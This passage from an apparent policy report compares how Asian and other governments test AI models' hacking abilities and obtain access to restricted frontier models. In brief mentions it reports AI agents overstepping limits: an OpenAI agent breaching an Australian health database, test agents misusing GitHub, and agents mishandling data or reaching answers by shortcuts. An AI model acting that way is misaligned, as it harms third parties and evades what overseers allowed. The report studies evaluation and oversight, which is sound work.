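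The benchmark also covers only one stage of an intrusion. A day before J-AISI published, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular had tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A Japanese agency that wanted to know whether GLM-5.3 could get through a company's network would have learned more from Irregular's work than from J-AISI's.

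### The cost of the run, and what J-AISI did with the result

One pass through the 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per task. It took 74.5 hours of recorded running time, which is only about three days even if the tasks run one after another. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than the other two models to reach the lowest tier, averaging 11.3 million on the 40 tasks that J-AISI could compare. It was still cheaper than Opus 4.8, at $3.70 against $7.26, because its tokens cost less.

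J-AISI gave the cost of the run in usage fees, which suggests that it used a copy of GLM-5.3 hosted by someone else, though it could have estimated the fees for a copy of its own. The result is therefore not evidence that the institute has the machines to host a large model. It would need those machines for work such as removing a model's refusals.

J-AISI published its result about nine weeks after the weights were due and six weeks after US CAISI. Neither money nor machine time explains the delay. British and American testers, who already had a working set-up and earlier scores, had needed seven days to test Kimi K3. J-AISI now has both, so its next test of this kind should be quicker.

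The most original part of the report is about defence. Security teams have far more vulnerabilities than they have time to repair, and they set priorities using ratings of technical severity, lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and estimates of which ones attackers will exploit soon. J-AISI's proposal, AI-MEVIS, would add information that none of these sources includes, about what a particular AI model can do with a particular flaw.

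When a new model appears able to exploit a flaw that earlier models could not, J-AISI proposes that a company first confirm from the code and the log that the model used that flaw. The company would then check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software, and whether it has installed the patch, before deciding how urgently to act. J-AISI says companies should treat a model's abilities as one factor among several, and should not delay a repair merely because no model has exploited the flaw in a test.

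The idea is sensible, but J-AISI has not tested whether it leads to better priorities. It also depends on results for flaws that companies have. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in a single program, all of which already have patches, and few companies will have one of them as their most urgent problem.

J-AISI borrowed the tasks, the scoring, the grading tool and the limit on turns, and its central finding confirmed what Z.ai and US CAISI had already reported. Its own contributions were to diagnose the faulty set-up, estimate costs and propose how to set repair priorities. This is a respectable first attempt, and it shows that J-AISI can competently run a public exploit benchmark, which the Cabinet Office did not think it could do in April. It is still unknown whether J-AISI could write such a test or run a model on a cyber range.

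### Forty-two models in Korea

Korea's AI safety institute had tested 42 models from Korean and foreign developers, the Korean science ministry said on 6 August, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. The tests covered offensive cyber ability, but Money Today does not report how many of the models were tested for hacking, which tests the institute used or how the models scored.

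Forty-two models is a large number for an institute that opened in November 2024. That is about two a month, which would be natural if the staff ran the same automated tests on each new model. This total is a poor measure of skill because a quick run of a public benchmark counts the same as a month of careful elicitation. Some of the 42 may come from joint work, such as the Network's July 2025 exercise on fraud and data leaks, in which the Korean institute tested six open-weight models.

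J-AISI's experience suggests that to judge the Korean results, outsiders would need the scores, the settings, the number of attempts, and some sign that staff had read the logs of the surprising failures. From the scores alone, GLM-5.3's 0.61 would have looked like any other low score in a list of 42.

Korea's institute had never tested a model before its release. Money Today reports that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models for inspection. The ministry did not say whether it would create one. KISA, the separate cyber agency, has gained access to Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the ministry's figure covers only the institute's work.

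### The Kanana evaluation

The one published result the ministry pointed to was for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. On 29 December 2025 the ministry announced that the model had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) describes this as the country's first such evaluation, done with its own tools to build expertise.

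MLex mentions no cyber part. Even if the benchmarks included questions about hacking, they probably would not have measured hacking ability. Safety benchmarks usually give higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful answers, while offensive cyber tests give higher scores to more capable attackers. A model could do well on a safety benchmark by refusing everything and still be dangerous in the hands of someone who removed its refusals.

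The comparison is also weak evidence about frontier models, because members of the Network had tested a version of Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier and the field had advanced a lot since then. But the Kanana evaluation counts in Korea's favour as a test of its own, because the institute used Korean tools on a Korean model, whereas J-AISI's hacking tests relied on an American benchmark. Designing and scoring a safety benchmark takes some of the skills needed to design a cyber test, but not the skill of building a machine that a model can really attack.

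### The ministry's comparison of countries

In August the ministry also argued that Korea was ahead in publishing evaluations. It told Money Today that governments had very rarely evaluated commercial models and released the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, France and Australia had never done so.

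The count for Britain was wrong. UK AISI had published its own results for Mythos Preview in April and for GPT-5.5 in May. It had also compared open and closed models and reported that the lag between them had shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year. The same Money Today article even describes a British test of an OpenAI model on a simulated company network with 32 stages.

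For Japan, the claim was defensible when the ministry made it. The Cabinet Office had said much the same in April, and J-AISI had not yet published any hacking results. The claim was no longer true by 2 October, when J-AISI published hacking scores for two of Anthropic's commercial models. The GLM-5.3 report then went well beyond what the ministry had announced about Kanana, at least on cyber risk.

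Whether the claim about the other countries is true depends on whether joint work counts. The ministry counted Britain's joint projects with the United States. By the same standard, it should count Singapore's work in late 2024, when the Singaporean, British and American institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B together and published their scores. Canada and France also took part in the Network's exercises, so "none at all" is true of them only if joint exercises don't count.

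### Japan and Korea on the grid

J-AISI's October tests used public benchmarks, so they belong in the top row of the grid. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 go in the left column because they are open-weight models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are closed and presumably go in the middle column, since nothing suggests that Anthropic gave J-AISI special access.

Korea is harder to place because Money Today does not identify the hacking tests among the 42 evaluations, so they could fall in any row. The Kanana evaluation used Korea's own tools and would belong in the bottom row if it were a hacking test. The hacking tests most likely belong in the left and middle columns because the institute tested only released models. The ministry's statement rules out pre-release access, but not the possibility that a developer supplied a model with its safeguards off.

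## What Singapore, Canada and France have published of their own testing

None of these three countries appears to have published a hacking test like J-AISI's on GLM-5.3, with named models, scores and a method that outsiders can check. Singapore has published tests of AI agents, but they measured things other than hacking ability. Canada's institute has published advice on how to report a test, and France's cyber agency has written about AI-assisted attacks, drawing mostly on other people's findings. These bodies may have run tests without publishing them, and the lack of a publication is stronger evidence that no test took place for some of them than for others.

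### Two meanings of "AI security"

Official texts use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI systems and protecting people from them. Tests of resistance measure how well an AI system withstands attacks, such as attempts to trick a shop's chatbot into revealing other people's orders, while tests of attack ability measure how well the system can carry out attacks itself.

A model's score on a test of hacking ability is very weak evidence of how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, and vice versa. GLM-5.3 is good at writing exploits, yet simple techniques get past its safeguards. A much weaker model might be just as easy to trick but unable to attack anything. The term "red-teaming" can be confusing because network defenders use it for a simulated break-in, while AI institutes usually mean an attempt to make an AI system misbehave.

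### Singapore: leaks, languages and agents

The Singapore institute's public tests have mostly concerned data leaks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* describes an event in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested whether generative AI apps would leak data in English and in regional languages. The apps behaved inconsistently, and their protections across languages were inadequate. Because people carried out the attacks, the challenge measured how well the apps resisted them, not how well AI models can hack.

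The institute also tested agents with its Korean counterpart and published a first account, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026), in January. A longer report followed, covering 12 routine tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. Some agents finished a task correctly but mishandled sensitive data, which a score for correct answers alone would have missed. The test measured carelessness more than skill at attacking, but the lesson still applies to hacking tests, where a model can return the right flag by a shortcut that only the transcript shows.

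Singapore's Moonshot software ran the main fraud tests in the Network's July 2025 exercise. This is also limited evidence that Singapore can test hacking abilities, because the agents used only simulated tools. Singapore's staff could probably adapt the software to run hacking tasks, but they would still need real targets, which are harder to make.

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is an agenda for researchers, not a report of tests. It notes that misuse has grown over the past year and has a companion report on managing the risks of autonomous agents.

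Singapore's Cyber Security Agency joined Google, the Government Technology Agency and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in a trial of AI agents that began in August 2025, according to *AI Agents Sandbox*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The partners published the outcome on 20 May 2026, reporting potential for automation and public services, along with risks to cybersecurity, privacy and oversight. The agency was studying agents for government use rather than agents that might attack a government. Its AI security guidelines, mentioned in eWeek's *Singapore Businesses Face Growing Risks as AI Goes Off Script*, also deal with protecting AI systems.

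*Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the agency responded to the model's attack ability by urging companies to install patches for all critical and high-severity flaws and to require a second proof of identity at login. The agency didn't need to test the model itself to give this advice, which is good whatever the model's exact abilities. The article also describes a 12 June agreement between IMDA and Microsoft to develop ways of testing models together, including how safely they work in different languages.

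In October, IMDA published a starter kit with a four-step method for organisations that want to test their own agents, and introduced an accreditation programme for outside testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. The kit covers safety and reliability. The accreditation programme could be more useful for hacking tests. Australia brought in outside specialists to run its share of the 2025 cyber tests, and accredited firms might let Singapore do the same. Singapore also set up a task force whose stated purpose is defence, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

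Singapore's national cybersecurity strategy, also from October, may create a need to compare AI models on cyber tasks. CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) reports that the country plans to use the "best available" models for cyber defence. To choose them, the government could rely on published scores or run the comparison itself.

That month, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that Singapore was running trials and experiments to develop internal capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). He was talking about how to use agents responsibly, and the remark in the headline was about detecting attacks, so neither was a promise to test models.

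Six days later K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said he had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon for real-time transparency and early warning of incidents, after an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). His remarks suggest that Singapore cannot yet measure these models independently, though even a government with an excellent testing team would want those warnings, because its own tests would not reveal an accident in a developer's systems.

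### Canada: advice on reporting, and a secretive cyber agency

The Canadian AI Safety Institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, about 20 months after it opened. The post gives useful advice on what evaluators should disclose when they report a test, so that readers can understand the results and use them responsibly. However, the institute's page lists no hacking results of its own.

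Canada's institute helped analyse the Network's cyber tests in 2025. Its web page lists an agreement on AI safety with Australia's industry department, which ran some of those tests. Canada could use that agreement to ask how a small country can organise such work.

Research that the institute funds through CIFAR is harder to trace. The institute's page describes the programme but doesn't list individual projects, so it is unclear whether any of them concern cyber misuse. Academics who built a hacking benchmark with this money would probably publish it under their own and their universities' names. Canada's funding might then be mentioned only in the acknowledgements, and a search of the institute's publications would miss the benchmark.

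Canada's deeper expertise in attacks is at the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency that includes the Cyber Centre. CSE has a workforce of 4,178, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*. It defends Canadian networks and also carries out cyber operations abroad. In one, it disabled a ransomware group's infrastructure and deleted stolen data offered on the dark web. The people who do this work could judge how good an AI attacker is, and CSE would not have to borrow them from another ministry.

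The report describes CSE's own use of AI as helping staff analyse complex data, make decisions faster and strengthen defences. It is an unclassified summary of the year to 31 March 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the Cyber Centre's access to it became public in June, so any work with that model would fall in the following year's report.

The Cyber Centre's statement came a day after news of a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'* that the agencies thought AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away.

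On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) told Canadian organisations that frontier models could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have from days or weeks to hours. It named no model that it had tested and gave no scores. It cited its earlier advisory and threat assessments, its contacts with AI companies and its part in Project Glasswing as the basis for the warning.

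The Cyber Centre may have been referring to testing when it said in the statement that its future work would include "assessing emerging capabilities" that could strengthen Canada's defences. Staff could do this by having Mythos look for flaws in government software and recording what it finds. They would learn a good deal about the model's hacking ability, but the number of flaws it found would depend on how secure the software was, so the result would be hard to compare with a benchmark score.

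### France: an assessment built on others' tests

France's most direct contribution to testing attack ability remains the benchmark of 13,000 prompts that it supplied to the Network in February 2025. Since then, officials have emphasised how well AI systems resist attack. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that INESIA had made evaluating the security of AI systems a priority, because nobody can yet give them guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software. He said that when an AI system behaves oddly, it is often impossible to tell whether someone has attacked it or the model has malfunctioned. Developers can't fix the problem with a simple patch and have to retrain the model.

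ANSSI's other work has the same emphasis. After a crisis exercise for the Paris AI summit, ANSSI (2025) published recommendations on securing the core of AI systems and monitoring them for attacks. The agency's work on AI also includes supporting the market for security products and certifying them, according to a presentation of that work. None of these activities required ANSSI to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

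ANSSI's 12-page assessment *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, published on 4 February 2026, has one chapter on attackers who use AI and another on attacks against AI systems. ANSSI wrote that it knew of no AI-assisted cyberattacks on French targets, and that it had not itself identified an AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone.

ANSSI gathered some of the evidence itself, while investigating incidents rather than testing models. Its staff had several times found websites that AI seemed to have generated, which hosted malicious code or profiled visitors. Much of the rest comes from about three dozen references, many of them to reports by security companies, Google and Microsoft.

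The only model tests behind ANSSI's judgement on exploits came from outside researchers. They tried about fifty generative AI models, and only three produced a working exploit, after many hours and with the help of several resources. ANSSI cites a July 2025 report by the security firm Forescout at this point in its assessment, so the tests were at least half a year old when the assessment came out. The assessment concluded that most available systems were too unstable and limited to find many unknown flaws quickly.

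That conclusion looked weaker in April, when Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. ANSSI had partly allowed for this by noting recent progress in AI tools for defenders and calling for regular reassessment. But an agency that relies on published tests learns about a jump in ability only when somebody else chooses to report it, and later still if it needs time to study the reports.

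The assessment gives a good reason to test models directly. ANSSI noted that attackers' progress is difficult to judge only by watching what they do to their targets. Incident responders see only the abilities that attackers have already used, and often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. A laboratory test can show what a model makes possible before anyone uses it in an attack.

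### What ANSSI's director told parliament

On 30 April the chairman of the inquiry asked Strubel whether ANSSI had access to Mythos and had been able to evaluate it. Strubel answered under oath that ANSSI had no access and was judging the model from indirect accounts, which called for some caution (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). This is the clearest official answer in any of the three countries because it explicitly rules out an ANSSI test of Mythos up to that date.

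Strubel nevertheless said the model could give a human attacker credible help in finding and exploiting flaws, but that a person still had to understand the target's network and link the steps of an attack. UK AISI had reported that month that Mythos Preview sometimes completed The Last Ones with no human directing it, which meant linking the steps itself. That range had no active defenders, so Strubel may still have been right about well-defended networks, though the Zero Energy results in December extended the finding to a hardened network. An agency with its own range and access to the model could have checked his claim about linking the steps in a few days.

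Two weeks later he appeared before the defence committee. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026), he said AI was making it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities and would probably bring a significant rise in incidents. He did not mention Mythos or any testing of models, but nobody asked him about either, so the omission means little.

His figures on ANSSI's workload are more informative. The agency has about 660 staff, handles roughly 1,360 incidents a year and can carry out about 50 security audits a year. France has some 300 operators of vital importance and thousands of systems. ANSSI's largest response to a single attack took 2,500 working days, or twenty people for six months. With that workload, the agency could probably spare few of its auditors to help build a cyber range.

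Strubel also told the committee that France has offensive cyber capabilities but keeps them outside ANSSI. At the April hearing he had said that it was not his role to know about or comment on them. The body that coordinates French cyber defence includes the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the military cyber command and the defence procurement agency. Any of them might have tested a model without ANSSI's director knowing or being free to say so. His answer under oath, though strong evidence about ANSSI, is therefore weak evidence about the French state as a whole.

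French industry had no independent assessment either. Campus Cyber, a hub for the French cybersecurity sector, brought together security managers, auditors and professional penetration testers to analyse the new models. In May, Campus Cyber's *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026) noted that most information about Mythos came from Anthropic and its partners, and that the few other sources were all American or British. The group called for an independent European assessment. It also expected openly available models of similar ability within six to ten months, an estimate that turned out to be a little too long. GLM-5.3, whose weights were due at the end of August, built almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

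### How much silence proves

An institute could have good reasons not to publish a hacking test it had run. A developer might have shared the model on condition that the results stay private. Published details could also help criminals or end up in training data. The institute might send its findings only to partner governments and its own country's cyber agency, which need them most.

An institute can test many more models than it publishes results for. Korea's had evaluated 42 by August, but the ministry pointed to one published result. Outsiders could not have known about most of this work if the ministry had not mentioned the total to the press.

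The less likely a body is to publish its tests, the less we can conclude from finding none. Suppose, using invented figures, that we start with a 50 per cent chance that a body has run a hacking test. If it would publish such a test 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17 per cent. If it would publish only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 47 per cent. Silence from a research institute is therefore stronger evidence that it has run no test than silence from an intelligence agency, which is less likely to publish.

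Singapore's institute publishes regularly on agents and has described its testing methods in detail, so if it had finished a hacking test, it would probably have published something about it, at least the method. The Canadian institute has published much less on any subject, so its lack of publications on hacking is weaker evidence that it hasn't finished a test. CSE works in secret by design, so its lack of publications is almost no evidence either way.

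Testing of closed models is harder to keep secret, because the developer knows who has access. Canada's access to Mythos became public when its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the Cyber Centre was among the newly authorised organisations (Reevely and Osman, 2026, *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*). Access is necessary for testing a restricted model but doesn't prove that testing took place. A developer may also thank government testers by name when it releases a model.

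An accident can also expose a test. According to UK AISI, agents it was testing in July misused the software platform GitHub, and the institute had to notify GitHub and work with it to remove what the agents had left behind. Anyone testing in secret with an open internet connection would run the same risk, and an outside company might then discover the test.

A body that builds its own range needs servers, software and people, so other traces might include procurement notices and job advertisements that mention offensive testing of AI agents. Its public warnings might contain a measurement that appears in nobody else's work, though the Cyber Centre's June statement and ANSSI's February assessment contain none. Foreign partners might also credit the body in a joint report, as the Network's report credited those who helped with its cyber tests.

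Official oversight would probably reveal little about any testing by CSE. The agency reported four ministerial authorisations for foreign cyber operations in 2025–26, but a test on its own isolated machines would not be a foreign operation and presumably would not add to that number. CSE also contributed to 26 external reviews and answered 454 questions from reviewers. A review could reveal a testing programme, but the public version might leave it out.

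Testing open-weight models leaves the fewest traces. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, and an agency that runs it on existing computers need not buy anything or tell anyone, so it could now test in secret with very little chance of discovery. Since the autumn, lack of access to Mythos has no longer explained why a country has no hacking results, because J-AISI tested a comparable model cheaply with a public benchmark.

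## Which models the five countries can reach

J-AISI could test GLM-5.3 because anyone can download it. The strongest models are closed, and their developers decide who may use them and for what. In 2026 several of the five countries got access to such models, but mainly so that cyber agencies and companies could find and fix flaws in their own systems. None of the five AI institutes is publicly known to have received a restricted or unreleased model to test it.

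### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Instead, it offered the model to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, under Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). About 50 organisations initially used the model to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

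UK AISI had access to the model for a different purpose and published test results within a week of the announcement. No Canadian department or company had access at that point, according to *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met Anthropic executives on 14 April and would not say whether he had asked for access.

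On 28 April the South Korean lawmaker Lee Haemin complained to a parliamentary committee that Britain had Mythos through its AI institute, while Korea had not been able to join Glasswing. The Asia Business Daily's *Science Committee Calls for Strategic Response to 'Mythos Shock'* quotes the vice science minister, Ryoo Jemyung, replying that the government was exploring membership. Korea later joined through KISA, but Glasswing members were using Mythos to fix their software, so joining did not give Korea's AI institute the access to test the model that Britain's institute had.

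On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so most of what is known about access in the five countries comes from their governments and the press.

Canada gave the clearest account of its access. Solomon told BetaKit that the government had access to Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (*Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*). He expected it to help defenders "test systems responsibly", meaning Canada's systems rather than Anthropic's, and protect government services and critical infrastructure. Reevely and Osman reported that he refused to name any other Canadian participant.

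The Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions joined in the same round, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies on fixing programs, but the government did not publicly say which office would operate the model or whether companies outside finance had access. The arrangement fits Project YATA-Shield, a package from May that, according to Sakamaki's *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (2026), urged agencies, infrastructure operators and software vendors to defend themselves with advanced AI tools.

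Korea's science ministry announced on 3 June that KISA had secured access by joining Glasswing. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were also on the Glasswing list. The ministry's announcement was premature, since on 12 June KISA had completed the paperwork for Anthropic's security requirements but was still waiting for a reply, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site.

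France's access is less clear. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, lists it among the countries with new participants, but their names are not public. ANSSI's director had told parliament in April that the agency had no access. As of 29 May, ANSSI had published no position on Mythos or on how it might obtain the model, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Techzine, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has gained access for defensive use only. French officials might learn something through ENISA, though it works for the whole EU.

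The Free Press Journal named only seven of more than 15 countries, so Singapore's absence from its list is weak evidence that Singapore is not a member. No Singaporean body appears to have announced membership. In May the digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that "the issue is not any single model like Mythos".

### KISA's trial of GPT-5.5 Cyber

KISA obtained an OpenAI model sooner. The science ministry decided on 26 May to join OpenAI's GTAC access programme, and by 12 June KISA had begun testing GPT-5.5 Cyber. This version has looser safeguards than OpenAI's other security offering, GPT-5.5 with TAC, and OpenAI allows penetration testing with it in a controlled environment.

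Of the five countries' known access to models, KISA's comes closest to what an offensive cyber test needs. But according to Digital Today, KISA was using it to find out whether the model helps people identify and respond to threats. If it does, KISA plans to use it to check open-source software and inspect key infrastructure. A trial like this can end with a decision to adopt the product without any estimate of how well the model attacks. KISA had not ruled out a separate red-team test.

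KISA had already worked with a Korean company to simulate an attack using Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which any customer could buy, and found seven vulnerabilities. The ministry then urgently called together the security chiefs of major companies and issued guidelines for chief executives. The result was a good reason to warn other companies, but it did not measure the model's hacking ability, because the number of flaws found also depends on how well a company is defended. To measure that ability, KISA would have to run several models against the same systems, several times each, and count the flaws they missed.

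### What the AI institutes have signed

J-AISI and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025, but it does not give J-AISI access to Anthropic's models. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarises it as an agreement to exchange information and best practices on methods for evaluating AI models, and does not mention supplying a model. Anthropic described the memorandum similarly, as work on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends.

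By contrast, the US institute, now US CAISI, receives major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release under agreements made in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. J-AISI can learn from Anthropic how to design a good test, which is useful to a new institute, but it still has to obtain the model some other way.

The Canadian institute gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" in April 2026, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This followed the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, when OpenAI did not immediately alert the authorities to the attacker's messages with ChatGPT. The protocols therefore probably concern when the company reports its users and have little to do with hacking. The institute also has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian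 AI company, as part of its plan for partnerships on safety research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Cohere could give the institute practice in working with a cooperative developer, though not on the strongest models.

| | Who has restricted access | Model and date | Stated use | What the AI institute has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The government (office not named) and several financial institutions | Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Finding and repairing flaws | Memorandum with Anthropic on test methods, October 2025 |
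| South Korea | KISA; reportedly Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | GPT-5.5 Cyber, by 12 June 2026; Mythos, membership confirmed 3 June, model pending on 12 June | Security checks, advice to industry | Released models only |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, others not named | Mythos Preview, 2 June 2026 | Protecting government and critical infrastructure | OpenAI's "protocols", April 2026; memorandum with Cohere |
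| France | Participants not named | Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Defence | — |
| Singapore | — | — | — | — |

A dash means that no access or agreement of this kind is publicly known.

### Why access for defence does not give a measurement

A body that joins Glasswing can use a very capable model on its own software. Testing the model on a cyber range and recording how far it gets might seem a small further step.

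Giving an institute the same access as Glasswing partners would be a small technical step. Anthropic monitors these partners for misuse but does not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the company's documentation. The institute would therefore mostly avoid the filters that make a failed test on the public service hard to interpret, though the model might still refuse some requests because of its training.

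The terms are a bigger obstacle, because partners may use the model only for defence. Anthropic counts penetration testing as a defensive task, so a cyber agency could perhaps argue that an attack on its own isolated range qualifies. The full terms are not public, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic would accept that argument or let a partner publish the resulting score. Lee and Brumley published scores for Mythos Preview, but under a collaboration agreement made for their research.

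Anthropic also chose the partners for reasons unrelated to testing. It said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An AI institute with 30 staff maintains no such code. In June, Anthropic said later rounds would give priority to "safety testers", infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software, which suggests that testers had not been a priority until then.

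In Canada and Korea, the cyber agency got access to the model and the AI institute did not. The agency's staff know how to attack a network, but they have urgent uses for the model and little reason to run the same task ten times to get a confidence interval. The institute's evaluators have a reason to run these repeated tests, so a government could second a few of them to the agency if the developer agreed to give them access. On paper, this would be easiest in Japan, where the National Cybersecurity Office is already a member body of J-AISI.

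### Testing before release

US CAISI gets models earlier than any of these arrangements allow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in its testing before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The Korean institute's total in August was similar, at 42, but none of its evaluations was of an unreleased model, so the US government could learn much more in time to act on it.

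An executive order of 2 June laid out a second, more formal scheme. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) adds that the model would then go first to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government select together.

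The order makes the American tests voluntary, although Money Today describes them as mandatory. Officials discussed the plan with the companies at the White House on 4 August. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting and did not disclose how it would evaluate the models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The participants also discussed excluding open-weight models.

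Thirty days would be much longer than the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. The five countries would gain little directly, since the benchmarks are classified and allies would need a separate arrangement to see any results. Canada's Cyber Centre probably has the best chance of getting one, because its parent agency already shares intelligence with the United States. If the US government helps pick the "trusted partners", it would also have a say in when an allied agency gets the model.

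Korea has no legal channel for testing unreleased models. The other four differ:

- Japan's governing party wants developers to submit their models to J-AISI before release, but none has publicly agreed to, and Japan does not appear to have a law that requires it.
- France has a legal channel through the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission holds the power. Even the Commission did not have Glasswing access on 28 April, when its spokesman said that Anthropic was "engaging in good faith".
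- Canada relies on voluntary memoranda such as the one with Cohere.
- Singapore relies on requests, such as its security minister's to four American companies in October, which put no obligation on them.

UK AISI received Mythos Preview and the five countries' institutes did not, probably because UK AISI had worked with Anthropic before. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute in November 2024, so Anthropic already knew the testers. The law does not explain the difference, because Britain, like the five countries, has no law requiring developers to give access to their models.

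### Eighteen days in June

The US government can override a developer's choice of who gets access. On 12 June, ten days after the Glasswing expansion, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

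The order came on the same day that Digital Today described KISA as waiting for Anthropic's reply. Two days later, the Korean newspaper Financial News reported that the order had also cut off the Korean government and the Korean companies in Glasswing from Mythos. The government was still checking the facts at the time. The order named Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so it may have affected the June participants less than the newspaper suggested.

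The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Around the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch.

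Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded to the U.S. controls on Anthropic by calling for "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI models that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*). A researcher at the Korean parliament's research service concluded that any high-performance model could become a strategic asset under government control (BizHanKook, *Chilling to the Bone*).

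The interruption matters to a testing institute because its work depends on repeating runs and on going back to an old model when a new one scores surprisingly. An institute that had started a three-week test on 8 June would have lost its model in the first week, through no fault of its own and with no way to appeal. It would be sensible to run the important comparisons early and keep complete logs, so that partial results are still usable.

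### Models released since the summer

Foreign access did not recover at once when the controls ended. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to some American organisations. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 worldwide and Mythos 5.1 again only to selected organisations in the United States, according to 김's *앤트로픽, 최상위 AI '페이블·미토스 5.1' 공개…한국은 페이블만 이용 가능* (2026). Since August Anthropic has also built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of that product benefit from the model's skill but can't run it on a cyber range.

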